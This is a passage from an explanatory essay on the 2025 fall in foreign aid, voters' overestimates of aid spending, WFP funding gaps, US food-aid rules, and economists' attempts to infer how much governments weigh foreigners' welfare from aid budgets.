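The OECD's Development Assistance Committee (DAC) collects aid figures from its 34 members, which include most of the large donors. The table gives the preliminary figures for 2025 from the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026).

| Donor | Aid in 2025 | Share of all DAC aid | Change from 2024, after inflation and exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|
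| Germany | $29.1 billion | 16.7% | −17.4% |
| United States | $29.0 billion | 16.6% | −56.9% |
| United Kingdom | $17.2 billion | 9.9% | −10.8% |
| Japan | $16.2 billion | 9.3% | −5.6% |
| France | $14.5 billion | 8.3% | −10.9% |
| All DAC members | $174.3 billion | 100% | −23.1% |

The total was 0.26% of the members' combined national income, down from 0.34% in 2024. If they had all met the 0.7% target, the total would have been about $470 billion. Only Norway (1.03%), Luxembourg (0.99%), Sweden (0.85%) and Denmark (0.72%) exceeded it. France gave 0.42% in the year its law had set for reaching 0.7%, according to Focus 2030's *Historic drop in Official Development Assistance in 2025* (2026). The United Kingdom gave 0.43%, according to Charity Times' *UK aid spend falls by over £1 billion in 2025*.

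Euronews (2026) puts American aid in 2024 at $65.5 billion, or 0.23% of national income. If national income were unchanged, the $29 billion given in 2025 would be about 0.1%. The United States has often been the largest donor in dollars while giving one of the smaller shares of its income.

Most of the American cut came from the closure of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had managed much of the country's aid. President Trump ordered the closure on taking office in January 2025, and the agency stopped operating that July. Well over 10,000 staff and contractors lost their jobs and the government cancelled thousands of programmes, according to The Straits Times' *A year after USAID shutdown, Americans still back foreign development aid*. *U.S. foreign aid is plunging in second Trump administration* (DeSilver, 2026) found that federal agencies paid out $47.3 billion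 in the fiscal year ending in September 2025, about $26 billion less than the year before and the lowest inflation-adjusted total since 2004. This figure is higher than the OECD's partly because it covers a different 12-month period and includes military aid, which doesn't count as ODA.

Part of the fall elsewhere had less to do with a change in attitude. Devpolicy Blog's *The confederacy of cutters* notes that some of the decline since 2023 reflects the end of temporary increases in donors' spending on refugees, COVID-19 vaccines and Ukraine. But cuts to core aid budgets accounted for the largest part of the 2025 fall.

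In June 2026, the OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) projected that aid would fall a further 6.9% in 2026, to 0.23% of national income, and to 0.21% by 2028. If donors kept giving the same share of their income as in 2025, aid would rise by 1.4% in 2026, so shrinking economies can't explain the decline. The United Kingdom is reducing its aid budget from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income, a change that ICAI's *UK aid spending to 2029* (2026) analyses.

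Even the reduced totals overstate how much goes to poor people abroad. Donors can count the cost of hosting refugees at home as aid, usually for the first year. In 2025 this came to $23.0 billion, nearly as much as the $23.5 billion that DAC countries gave directly to the least developed countries. In the United Kingdom it took up over 18% of the aid budget. Strategy also affects where the money goes. Ukraine received $44.9 billion, including loans and grants from European Union institutions, while all of sub-Saharan Africa received $29.2 billion.

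### What voters think their governments spend

Most people in rich countries believe that their governments give far more than this. In *Budgetary Illusions*, Goldberg and Woodworth (2026) collected American surveys going back to 1963. For decades, the typical respondent has guessed that foreign aid takes 20% to 25% of the federal budget, when the real figure is about 1%. College graduates guess 10% to 15%.

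People outside the United States also overestimate aid spending. Ifop surveyed 7,016 adults in the G7 countries for *G7 Countries’ Views on International Cooperation* (2026). Focus 2030's *Public opinion in G7 countries on international partnerships* reports that only 2% knew their country spent less than 1% of its budget on international cooperation, while 36% thought it spent more than 20%. The average guess was 25.4% in the United States, 15.2% in the United Kingdom and 14.7% in France, according to the Financial Times' *G7 citizens overstate foreign aid spending by 20 times, survey suggests*.

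This makes it hard to interpret the common complaint that a country gives too much. Someone who thinks aid takes 25% of the budget and wants to cut it to 10% is in effect asking for ten times the real amount. In February 2025, the health research organisation KFF found that Americans' average guess was 26%. When KFF told them the true figure was about 1%, the share who thought the country spent too much fell from 58% to 34%, as CIDRAP's *KFF poll reveals support for USAID, misconceptions on aid for global health* reports. But by 2025, 62% of Republicans who had said aid was too high still thought so after learning the true figure, compared with 34% of such Democrats.

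People give generous answers when surveys ask how much they want to spend on aid. The Program for Public Consultation's *Large Bipartisan Majorities Oppose Deep Cuts to Foreign Aid* reports that 89% of the 1,160 adults polled in February 2025 wanted to spend at least 1% of the federal budget on aid. The median answer was 10%. Voice of the People's *US Spending on Foreign Aid* explains that respondents gave these answers even though they had read that the real share was 1% and that this cost the median taxpayer about $60 a year.

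When the same people looked at six kinds of aid one at a time, with the cost of each in dollars, no more than 36% chose to increase any one of them. That is hard to reconcile with a wish for ten times as much aid, so the survey does not show that half of Americans want to pay $600. "Ten percent" may sound like a modest share to someone who has never had to divide up a budget. The question about each programme is probably the better guide, and there the most common wish was to keep spending about the same or raise it somewhat.

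Later polls had similar results. The Rockefeller Foundation's *An American Perspective on Foreign Aid* (2026) found that, after hearing that aid had been 1% of the budget, 41% of American voters considered this about right and 37% too low. The foundation funds aid work and its questionnaire included favourable information, so its results may overstate support for aid. Across the G7 countries in Ifop's survey, 54% wanted to keep aid at its current level, 13% wanted more and a third wanted less. KFF (2026) found in April that 45% of Americans wanted their country to take a leading or major part in improving health in developing countries, the lowest share since it began asking in 2016.

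People also answer differently when the question mentions another use for the money. In January 2025, 45% of the British public wanted to maintain or increase aid, according to Bond (2025), a network of aid charities. The next month the government announced it would cut aid to pay for defence, and YouGov's *Britons support cutting overseas aid to increase defence spending* found 65% in favour and 20% against. A question with a trade-off is closer to a real budget decision, but people who believe aid takes 15% of the budget will also overestimate how much defence a cut can buy.

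Public opinion therefore gives no clear evidence that voters demanded budgets as small as today's or would accept much larger ones. It also does not show what ministers value, since ministers know the real figures.

### How much of the need for food do donors meet?

The World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations agency that delivers food and cash in emergencies, relies on voluntary contributions, mostly from governments. Each November it publishes a plan for the following year, which lets readers compare a need unusually directly with what governments pay towards it.

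| Year | People WFP planned to help | Cost of the plan | Money received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 123 million | $16.9 billion | $6.4 billion (forecast in late 2025) |
| 2026 | 110 million | $13 billion | About half by November |
| 2027 | 91 million | $12.1 billion | |

Receipts were forecast to fall 40% in 2025, from about $10 billion the year before, according to Reporter.gr's *«Καμπανάκι» ΟΗΕ για επιδείνωση της κρίσης πείνας*, a Greek version of a Reuters report. Arab News' *UN cuts food aid target despite looming hunger crisis* reported in November 2026 that donors had covered only half of that year's plan.

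The plans have become cheaper largely because WFP expects less money. For 2026, it estimated that 318 million people would face crisis levels of hunger, meaning they would go short of food or could eat only by selling things they need, such as livestock or tools. It aimed to reach about a third of them (allAfrica, 2025). The plan for 2027 again covers about a third, this time of 266 million people, according to WAM's *WFP will require $12.1 billion to assist 91 million people in 2027* (2026). Anyone who compared receipts only with the cost of each plan would think donors were closer to meeting the need whenever WFP lowered its target.

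The DAC countries could clearly afford the missing half of the 2026 plan, about $6.5 billion, which is roughly 0.01% of their national income. Money alone would not end hunger, because armies and militias often stop food from reaching people in places such as Sudan, but WFP says it is turning people away for lack of funds.

### Food aid that also pays farmers and shipping companies

Some spending on food aid serves purposes other than feeding people. Since 1954, the main American programme, Food for Peace, has mostly shipped food grown in the United States. The law requires at least half of American food aid, by weight, to travel on American-flagged ships, which usually charge more than foreign ones. From the late 1980s until 2012, the minimum was three quarters.

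In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, measured what these rules cost by comparing American shipments with similar food that WFP bought in or near the countries that needed it. WFP's food cost 34% less in sub-Saharan Africa and 29% less in Asia, but almost the same in Latin America. A 34% saving means that the same budget could buy about one and a half times as much food. American food also took longer to arrive. In ten African countries it took an average of 147 days, compared with 35 days for food from the same country and 41 days for food from elsewhere in the region.

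In 2015 the GAO estimated that the shipping rule had raised the cost of transporting food aid by 23%, or $107 million, between April 2011 and September 2014. Supporters of the rule say it keeps ships and trained sailors available for wartime, but the GAO found it unclear whether the rule achieved this.

The US government also shipped American food abroad for charities to sell there to pay for development projects. The GAO reported in 2011 that USAID's sales recovered on average 76% of what the government had spent on buying and shipping the food, and the Department of Agriculture's sales only 58%. Over three years, this practice lost $219 million that could have gone directly to projects.

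These rules make it harder to infer concern from spending. If a government spends $100 on American grain that it could have bought in Kenya for $66, the other $34 helps farmers and shipping companies at home, so counting the full $100 as concern for hungry Kenyans would overstate that concern. But abolishing the rules might not free the money for cheaper food, because some legislators may vote for food aid only because it helps those farmers and companies. The United States has also long had a separate emergency fund that can be used to pay for local food, cash and vouchers, so the rules apply to only part of its food aid. Canada dropped its own requirement to buy Canadian food in 2008.

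### One country's food spending at home and abroad

The United States is useful for comparison because it runs large food programmes both at home and abroad. The figures below are for 2024, before the cuts.

The main food programme within the United States is the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps), which gives poor households money for groceries. According to the Department of Agriculture, SNAP cost $99.8 billion in fiscal 2024, and 47.9 million Americans lived in households that had trouble affording enough food at some point in the year. SNAP spending was therefore about $2,080 for each of those people.

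The OECD projects that food aid from DAC countries will fall by $2.6 billion, or 44.5%, between 2024 and 2026, which implies a total of about $5.8 billion in 2024. The United States gave two thirds of this, or about $3.9 billion. The *Global Report on Food Crises*, an annual assessment by United Nations agencies and others, counted about 295 million people in acute hunger that year, so US food aid came to about $13 for each of them.

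The United States therefore spent about 160 times as much per needy person at home as abroad. The figure depends on what counts as food aid. WFP alone received about $4.5 billion from the United States in 2024, so the OECD's category probably leaves out some emergency relief. If food aid is counted as $4.5 billion, the ratio is about 140.

### Why a spending ratio is not a welfare weight

Concluding that the United States values a citizen's welfare 160 times as much as a foreigner's requires a particular assumption about how quickly the benefit of extra spending falls. The first dollars may keep someone alive, while later ones may only improve their diet.

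Suppose that when a programme spends x dollars per person, the benefit of one more dollar is proportional to

1 / xᵏ

where k is the curvature of the benefit. If k is 1, doubling the spending halves the value of the next dollar. If k is 2, doubling it cuts that value to a quarter. A government that has divided its money as well as possible by its own standards can't gain by moving a dollar from one group to the other. With a weight of 1 for citizens and w for foreigners, this means

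1 / (home spending per person)ᵏ = w / (spending abroad per person)ᵏ

and therefore

1/w = (home spending per person / spending abroad per person)ᵏ

The number of people in each group doesn't appear in the equation because spreading a dollar over twice as many people gives each of them half as much and leaves the total benefit the same. The left-hand side, 1/w, is how many times more a citizen's welfare counts than a foreigner's. The table shows 1/w for an example with round numbers, $2,000 at home and $20 abroad, and for the American figures.

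| Curvature k | Weight ratio with $2,000 and $20 | Weight ratio with $2,080 and $13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 13 |
| 1 | 100 | 160 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 25,600 |

The same budget can imply that a foreigner counts for about a thirteenth as much as a citizen or less than a twenty-thousandth as much, depending on k. The spending ratio equals the weight ratio only when k is 1, as in Horner and colleagues' model of gifts, which used logarithms. An observer can't work out k from the budget alone and has to find out separately how much good food spending does at different levels.

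A high k also magnifies the effect of any change in spending on the weight ratio. If American food aid fell by the 44.5% that the OECD projects for all donors, and spending at home stayed the same, the spending ratio would rise from 160 to about 290. With k at 2, the weight ratio would more than triple, to about 83,000.

If the two groups count equally, the calculation implies that the government should spend the same amount on each person, whatever the value of k above zero. Dividing the combined $103.7 billion equally would give about $302 per person. This result is strange because $302 buys much less food in Ohio than in Niger, and a person in Ohio probably has more to eat already. The formula leaves out both facts, along with the difficulty of delivering food.

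If a dollar buys p times as much food abroad as at home, the weight ratio has to be multiplied by p¹⁻ᵏ. When food abroad costs a third as much (p = 3), the American ratio becomes 22 for k = 0.5, stays at 160 for k = 1 and falls to about 8,500 for k = 2. Cheaper food means that each extra dollar does more good, so low spending suggests less concern. But the money already spent has also bought more food, which makes the next meal less urgent, and this second effect is stronger when k is above 1.

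Losses in delivery work like higher prices. The share of the money that reaches people as food, s, replaces p in the same formula. If s is 0.5 and there is no difference in prices, the ratio falls from 13 to 9 for k = 0.5, but doubles to 51,200 for k = 2. When k = 2, the losses leave people with so little that another dollar of aid would be worth more to them than if nothing were lost, even though half of it disappears, so waste doesn't always justify a small budget.

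**Other sources of food.** Nobody could live on $13 of food a year. Hungry people also eat what they grow, buy, or receive from relatives and other donors, and Americans on SNAP spend some of their own money on groceries. Suppose that, apart from these programmes, an American in need has $3,000 worth of food a year and a hungry person abroad has $200 worth. The totals are then $5,080 and $213, which give weight ratios of about 5, 24 and 570 for the three values of k. For k = 2, counting this other food makes the implied weight on foreigners 45 times as high.

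The $13 figure is also an average over people who received very different amounts. WFP's 2026 plan would cost about $118 for each person it aims to help, while SNAP cost about $2,390 for each of the 41.7 million people who used it in a typical month of 2024. The second amount is only about 20 times the first. Much of the gap between home and abroad therefore comes from how many hungry people get any help at all, which a formula that spreads the money evenly over everyone in need can't show.

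## What weight on foreigners' welfare does foreign aid imply?

The comparison of food budgets depended heavily on what hungry people have besides the aid. For this reason, economists who infer welfare weights from foreign aid usually compare people's total incomes rather than what one programme spends on them. Like the food calculation, their method assumes that the government has divided its money as well as possible by its own standards.

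### The last dollar

Suppose a government has one more dollar to spend. Let V_home be the social value of an extra dollar to a citizen, and V_abroad the value of an extra dollar to someone in a poorer country. If the government sends the dollar abroad, only the share s arrives, and the government multiplies the resulting gain by the welfare weight w. The dollar is then worth w × s × V_abroad. If this is more than V_home, the government should give more aid, and if it is less, the government has already given too much. The budget is right, by the government's own standards, when

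V_home = w × s × V_abroad

The official who expected half of Amina's money to go missing was at this point when w was 0.4, since 0.4 × 0.5 × 5 = 1.

If a government gives a country nothing, its budget implies only the weaker condition that w × s × V_abroad is no more than V_home. This sets an upper limit on w × s but doesn't show how far below the limit w × s is.

To get a number, an observer has to decide how much more a dollar is worth to a poor person than to a rich one. The usual assumption is that the value of an extra dollar to someone with income y is proportional to

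1 / y^ε

where ε is inequality aversion. This has the same form as the curvature k in the food calculation, but y is everything the person has to live on. When people in the donor country are R times as rich as the recipients, a dollar is worth R^ε times as much to the recipients, and the condition becomes

w × s × R^ε = 1

With a 50-fold gap and an ε of 1, for example, w × s is 0.02.

### Bono, O'Neill and a tax on the whole world

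In May 2002 the singer Bono and the US treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, toured Africa together and argued about aid. Bono wanted much more, while O'Neill thought that waste and corruption had kept past aid from doing much good. In *Why World Redistribution Fails* (2002; journal version 2005), Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki calculated how little concern for foreigners, or how much waste, would explain the amount of aid the United States gave.

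They first tested another explanation, that the taxes needed to pay for more aid would discourage too much work. Their model covers 118 countries with about 93% of the world's people. In the model, each country taxes all income at one flat rate and pays every citizen the same sum. A higher rate makes the country more equal, but people work less. The researchers matched the model to each country's average income, inequality and prices, then found the best rate for each country.

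When countries redistribute only among their own citizens, the average tax rate is 41%, but world inequality hardly changes. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone consumes the same amount and 1 when one person consumes everything, falls from 0.695 without taxes to 0.689. Most inequality is between countries, and a country can't reduce that by taxing its own rich to help its own poor.

Kopczuk and colleagues then replaced these systems with a single world tax, set by a planner who counts everyone equally. The planner chooses a rate of 62% and pays everyone $3,112 a year, which was more than the average income in 73 of the countries. The United States would send $16,432 per person abroad. People would work less than half as much on average, mostly because those in poor countries would cut back, but the Gini coefficient would fall to 0.25 and average welfare would rise. So the fact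 that transfers discourage work can't explain why real transfers are so small. In 1998 the United States gave $8.8 billion in aid, which was 0.10% of national income, or $33 per American.

The remaining explanations are low concern and waste. Kopczuk and colleagues assumed that American money would go to another country's government, which would make the best use of it that its own tax system allowed. They calculated the value of an extra dollar in each country, adjusted it for local prices, and solved for w × s. The world average was 0.16, but that includes rich countries such as France, at 0.82. The figure was 0.08 for Poland, 0.0035 for India and 0.0005 for Ethiopia.

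The condition contains only the product of w and s, so it can't show whether Bono or O'Neill was right. The figure for Ethiopia fits a government that expects every dollar to arrive but counts an Ethiopian's welfare at 1/2,000 of an American's, and it fits just as well one that counts the two equally but expects one dollar in 2,000 to arrive. If the government expects 5% to arrive, w is 0.01.

Kopczuk and colleagues prefer to use the figures to show how much waste a government must believe in if it values foreigners as much as Americans. On their assumptions, a minister who claimed a w of 1 and defended the 1998 budget would have to believe that 99.95% of any aid to Ethiopia is wasted, which is far more than most people who complain about waste in aid have in mind.

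### How little the weights depend on aid

These figures are a poor measure of American generosity because they depend very little on how much the United States gave. Kopczuk and colleagues calculated the value of a dollar in each country by assuming that no money crosses borders. This is why France has a weight of 0.82 even though it receives no American aid. The 0.82 is only an upper limit, above which the United States would want to send France money.

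We can roughly reproduce the published figures without using any aid data. In the model, people care about consumption and leisure, with shares of 0.37 and 0.63, and society dislikes unequal welfare to a degree that Kopczuk and colleagues set at v = 2. If we hold leisure fixed, the value of extra consumption falls as though ε were 1.37. This gives

w × s ≈ p × (c_abroad / c_US)^1.37

where c is average consumption at American prices and p is the country's price level relative to the American one. A low p reduces the weight, because a dollar buys more where prices are low and so does more good. Average consumption in the United States is about $29,100 in the model.

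| Country | Average consumption at American prices | Price level (US = 1) | w × s in Kopczuk and colleagues | w × s from consumption and prices alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | $20,500 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Poland | $7,100 | 0.57 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Peru | $4,400 | 0.50 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| India | $1,200 | 0.33 | 0.0035 | 0.0041 |
| Ethiopia | $390 | 0.22 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 |

The small differences between the last two columns probably come from inequality within each country, which the short formula ignores.

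The figures also imply that the United States gave a Peruvian about 67 times the weight of an Ethiopian, after allowing for waste. The ratio is this large because Ethiopians were much poorer and American aid was far too small to change that. It is hard to believe that any official cared 67 times as much about Peruvians, or expected 67 times as much of the money to arrive in Peru.

A larger aid budget would hardly have raised the weights. Suppose a donor country has 300 million people with $30,000 each, 3 billion people abroad have $600 each, ε is 1.5, and all the aid arrives.

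| Aid as a share of the donor's income | Income gap after aid | Implied w |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | At most 0.0028 |
| 0.1% | 49.7 | 0.0029 |
| 1% | 47.1 | 0.0031 |
| 18% | 21.6 | 0.0100 |

A government that gives 1% of its income has an implied weight only 8% higher than one that gives 0.1%. The method would therefore hardly distinguish Norway, which gives about 1%, from the United States in 1998, which gave about 0.1%. A donor with a weight of 0.01 would give away 18% of its income, far more than any government gives.

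The calculation shows that governments would give vastly more aid than they do if they cared equally about everyone, expected most aid to arrive and acted accordingly. It is much less useful for measuring how far a particular government falls short of equal concern, because every realistic budget gives nearly the same answer. It also assumes that the government optimises perfectly. A government with a weight of 0.01 that moved only slowly towards its best budget could look for decades like one with a weight of 0.003.

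Some climate economists deliberately choose weights in a similar way. They want advice on carbon emissions alone, but without such weights, a model that maximises the world's welfare would also recommend large transfers from rich to poor countries. They therefore use Negishi weights, which are inversely proportional to the value of an extra dollar in each region, so that moving money between regions brings no gain. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) reports critics' objection that such models treat welfare in rich countries as more valuable. But Negishi weights come from the existing distribution of income, and don't require anyone to have decided that a rich person matters more.

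### A different welfare function

The weights depend much more on how much society values equality than on the aid budget. Kopczuk and colleagues repeated their calculation with v at 0.5 and 5. The same approximation gives an ε of about 0.8, 1.4 and 2.5 for the three values of v.

| v | Approximate ε | w × s for Poland | w × s for India | World average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.0235 | 0.20 |
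| 2 | 1.4 | 0.080 | 0.0035 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.013 | 0.0001 | 0.14 |

India's figure changes by a factor of more than 200, while the world average hardly changes because rich countries contribute so much of it. Kopczuk and colleagues quote 0.32 and 0.19 for India when they discuss these results, but those are India's weights under the world tax, after enormous transfers.

A more egalitarian government therefore looks more indifferent to foreigners. If it believes that a dollar does a poor person thousands of times as much good as it does a rich person, its failure to send the dollar abroad is harder to explain than if it believed that money matters about equally to everyone.

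Other simplifications could change the figures. The transfers in the model reach a whole country through its tax system. If donors could send money directly to the poorest people, each dollar would do more good and the implied weights would be lower still. The model also covers a single period, so it leaves out any effect of aid on later growth.

### The leaky bucket

Because so much depends on ε, several economists have tried to measure it directly. In 1975 Arthur Okun proposed a thought experiment in which you can take a dollar from someone with an income of $5,000 and carry it in a leaky bucket to someone with an income of $1,000. How much of the dollar could leak out before you would rather not move it?

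With a fivefold gap, the smallest arriving share you would accept is 1/5^ε. A minimum of 45% implies an ε of 0.5, 20% implies 1, and 4% implies 2.

*Measuring International Inequality Aversion* (Tol 2008) applied this idea to development aid. Kopczuk and colleagues chose a welfare function and inferred w × s. Tol instead assumed that w is 1, tried different values of s, and inferred ε. Tol treated the rich countries of the OECD as a single planner for the world, which Tol calls a "leap of faith", and assumed that everyone in a country has its average income. The estimated ε is the value at which the donors' welfare loss from giving aid equals the recipients' welfare gain.

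| Share that arrives (s) | ε in 1965 | ε in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.02 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| 20% | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

If no aid is lost in transfer, the implied ε is 0, because only a planner who was indifferent to inequality would stop giving before the gap closed. Assuming more waste makes the donors appear more egalitarian.

Tol concluded from the fall in ε that OECD countries had grown less averse to inequality between themselves and others. But the calculation assumes the same leak in every year, and total aid hardly affects the answer. In the version of the condition used in *International Inequity Aversion and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Tol 2009), doubling every country's aid doubles both the donors' loss and the recipients' gain, so ε doesn't change.

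The trend must therefore come from incomes and from which countries gave and received the aid. If we treat donors and recipients as two groups and set s at 10%, an ε of 0.79 implies that donors are about 18 times as rich as recipients, and an ε of 0.54 implies about 70 times. Donors who tolerate the same leak across a wider income gap seem to care less about inequality, but nobody measured whether the leak stayed the same or whether donors thought it did. These ratios also overstate the gap in living standards, because Tol converted incomes at market exchange rates, which ignore the lower prices in poor countries.

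### Two conclusions from the same data

Tol used the same aid data in two papers and obtained almost the same values of ε in both. Yet Tol concluded in the 2008 paper that rich countries would prefer more inequality between rich and poor countries, and in the 2009 paper that they dislike this inequality, and increasingly so.

The difference comes from splitting ε into two parts. A dollar may matter more to a poor person because it does more for that person's own utility, and society may also give extra weight to people whose utility is low. Tol calls the parameter for the first effect risk aversion, η, because the same curve explains why people avoid gambles. The parameter for the second is pure inequality aversion, ω. Utility is proportional to y^(1−η), and social welfare adds up each person's utility raised to the power 1 − ω. Combining the two steps raises income to the power (1 − η)(1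 − ω), which must equal 1 − ε. Therefore

ε = η + ω − ηω

and, unless η is exactly 1,

ω = (ε − η) / (1 − η)

The aid data give only ε, so ω depends on the η the researcher chooses. The table uses Tol's estimates for the case where 10% of aid arrives.

| Risk aversion η | ω in 1965 (ε = 0.79) | ω in 2005 (ε = 0.54) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | −1.1 | −3.6 |
| 1 | Undefined | Undefined |
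| 1.49 | 1.43 | 1.94 |

In 2008 Tol concluded that ω must be negative because most estimates of η are 1 or more, well above ε. But an ε below η makes ω negative only if η is less than 1. In 2009 Tol used an estimate of 1.49 for η from a study of 20 OECD countries. This makes both the top and the bottom of the fraction negative, so ω is positive, and it rises over time.

However, the planner here gives less weight to a poorer person's utility than to a richer person's, so it would be strange to interpret the positive ω as a dislike of inequality. Suppose one person is 50 times as rich as another. With an η of 1.49, an extra dollar adds about 340 times as much to the poorer person's utility as to the richer person's. With an ε of 0.54, the planner values that dollar only about 8 times as much when it goes to the poorer person. The planner therefore counts a gain in the poorer person's utility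 at about 1/41 of the same gain for the richer person.

The sign of ω is misleading because utility in Tol's formula is negative whenever η is above 1. The poorer person's utility is then larger in absolute value, so a positive ω gives that person less weight instead of more. The planner favours the rich person's utility if η is greater than ε and the poor person's if η is smaller, whether or not η is above 1. On Tol's assumptions, the 2008 conclusion was therefore closer to the truth.

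But the supposed world planner is a group of rich countries deciding how much of their own money to give away. They may have no liking for inequality and simply care more about their own citizens. Tol mentions in a footnote that the estimates could reflect altruism instead. In that case, the 1/41 is an estimate of the welfare weight w, which the calculation assumed was 1.

### Why aid looks less egalitarian than taxes

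An ε of 0.54 is low compared with the values implied by governments' domestic policies. *Inequality Aversion for Climate Policy* (Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek, 2024) collected 435 estimates of ε from 24 studies. Some studies asked people to choose between imaginary societies or transfers, and others inferred ε from real policies. Estimates from whole tax systems or income distributions were mostly between 1 and 2. Estimates from foreign aid were below 1, as were most of those from transfers between two specified people.

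An ε of 1 is a natural dividing line, because a 1% rise in income is then equally valuable whoever receives it. If ε is 0.54, a 1% rise is worth about six times as much when it goes to someone 50 times as rich. Many donor governments tax the rich at a higher rate, which they would have little reason to do if they believed this.

Del Campo and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. When people judge a whole tax system, they don't single out anyone as the loser, whereas in foreign aid everyone knows which country is paying. Loss aversion may strengthen this effect. People may also see redistribution at home as part of a bargain that makes their own society better, but see aid as charity. In a 2021 draft, Del Campo and colleagues add that people may care more about their neighbours than about foreigners they don't know.

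One study in the review helps to separate these reasons. It asked people about the distribution of income across the world without saying which country would pay, and found an ε between 2 and 3. Although the choices were hypothetical, this suggests that people do object to inequality between countries, but less strongly when their own country would have to pay.

In their review, Del Campo and colleagues also tried to replace Tol's range of leaks with evidence. They found 15 figures for the share of aid that goes missing, ranging from 8% to 96% and averaging 79%. If about 20% of aid arrives, Tol's data give an ε of 0.55 in 1965 and 0.39 in 2005. But the average depends heavily on a single study of education in Zambia, which supplied 11 of the 15 figures and found losses of around 90%. Weighting the four studies equally would lower the average loss to about 64% and ε in 2005 to about 0.25.

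Del Campo and colleagues also estimated ε separately for seven countries that funded education in Zambia. Norway had the lowest, at 0.52, while the United States had 0.65 and Japan 0.74. Norway's low estimate does not show that it is the least egalitarian of the seven, because the method treats a larger loss as a sign of greater willingness to help despite the waste. The study reported that 89% of Norway's money went missing, compared with 94% for the United States and Japan.

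Okun asked how large a leak someone would accept, but an audit measures only how much leaked. If donors knew about the leak and gave anyway, their ε must have been at least as high as the estimate, assuming w was 1. If they didn't know, the leak shows nothing about their values. For example, if a donor mistakenly expected 80% of the aid to arrive, the fact that only 6% did doesn't make them unusually egalitarian.

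Surveys could in principle measure ε without relying on aid, but their estimates vary too. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024) cites a survey of students in which the average ε was 2.9, and argues that the framing of the question can push people towards high values. In *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026), estimates for different parts of the United Kingdom ranged from 0.41 to 0.52. That study asked about steps on a numbered scale, so its figures aren't directly comparable with estimates based on dollars.

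Del Campo and colleagues call it a "heroic assumption" that existing policies reflect what people believe is right. Tax rates and aid budgets also reflect who has power. Del Campo and colleagues consider such estimates useful mainly as a benchmark, or for people who want climate policy to be consistent with other policies. The choice of benchmark has large effects. In Tol's 2009 calculations, the estimated harm from a tonne of carbon was $20 with the ε of 0.54 inferred from aid, and $87 with an ε of 2.

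### One budget with many explanations

Kopczuk and colleagues held ε fixed and solved for w × s, while Tol held w and s fixed and solved for ε. Both used a single condition with three unknowns:

w × s × R^ε = 1

The same aid budget can fit very different values of w and ε. Suppose donors are 50 times as rich as recipients and 20% of the aid arrives. If the donor counts foreigners and citizens equally, so that w is 1, then 50^ε must be 5 and ε is 0.41, which means the donor isn't very troubled by inequality. If the donor instead dislikes inequality strongly, with ε at 1.5, a typical value from domestic taxes, then 50^ε is about 354 and w is 1/71, so the donor hardly counts foreigners.

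The table gives the w that fits this budget for other combinations.

| ε | All of the aid arrives | 20% arrives | 5% arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 1/5 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1/50 | 1/10 | 2/5 |
| 1.5 | 1/354 | 1/71 | 1/18 |
| 2 | 1/2,500 | 1/500 | 1/125 |

The donor gives a foreigner's welfare four times the weight of a citizen's in the top right corner and almost no weight in the bottom left.

The same ambiguity arises in climate treaties. *International Climate Policy and Regional Welfare Weights* (2010) inferred the weight placed on each region's welfare from how the Kyoto Protocol and a later European Union proposal divided the burden of cutting emissions. The European proposal seemed to favour developing countries when the calculation ignored income differences, but was not at all generous to them when the calculation accounted for those differences.

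Most estimates from domestic taxes imply that ε is between 1 and 2. If so, and if a fifth of aid arrives, w is between 1/10 and 1/500. Waste alone is an implausible explanation for the low level of aid, because w could be 1 only if no more than 2% of the money arrived, and even the worst figure in the review was 4%. But this assumes that a government uses the same ε for inequality at home and abroad. Someone who thinks that citizens owe each other equality, and owe foreigners only basic help, would reject that assumption, and might say that the government gives foreigners' welfare full weight but has a different goal for them.

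How a donor divides aid among recipients could help to separate these explanations, just as varying the stakes helped to separate the ministry's concern from its noise. If one country is half as rich as another, a dollar there is worth 2.8 times as much to a donor with an ε of 1.5, but only 1.3 times as much to a donor with an ε of 0.41. The more egalitarian donor should therefore concentrate its aid much more on the poorest countries. This comparison works only if w and s are the same for every recipient. Donors expect more waste in some countries than in others and often favour their allies, so a donor that sends little to the poorest countries might still have a high ε.

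## Do low aid budgets show low concern or something else?

A small aid budget is good evidence of low concern only if the people who set it know how much good the money would do, spend it purely for that purpose, and act as a single decision-maker. Officials who care might still give little because they expect waste. They might also underestimate the good done by aid that arrives in full, wait for other donors to pay, use aid to buy influence, or answer to voters and lobbies who want something else. Or they might think that a government should put its own citizens first, without thinking that foreigners' lives matter less. All of these would produce small budgets, so an observer has to look for situations in which they would lead to different behaviour than low concern would.

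### Officials who respond weakly to impact

People struggle to feel that a programme is a thousand times better when it helps a thousand times as many people. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, measured how much this affects those who advise on spending. They surveyed 191 employees of 22 American federal agencies, mostly in high-ranking jobs that involve evidence about government programmes. Each official read descriptions of six hypothetical programmes and chose the highest cost at which each programme would be worth funding, from a list ranging from less than $1,000 to $1 billion.

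The descriptions varied in how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it changed an outcome that matters in itself or only a step towards one. Toma and Bell combined these features into person-years of impact. Suppose an advertisement for a health group reaches 1 million people, and 10% of them click on it who otherwise wouldn't have. If 1 in 100 of those people joins the group for a year, the impact is 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 1, or 1,000 person-years. Other versions of a programme had 10, 100 or 1,000 times the impact of the weakest one.

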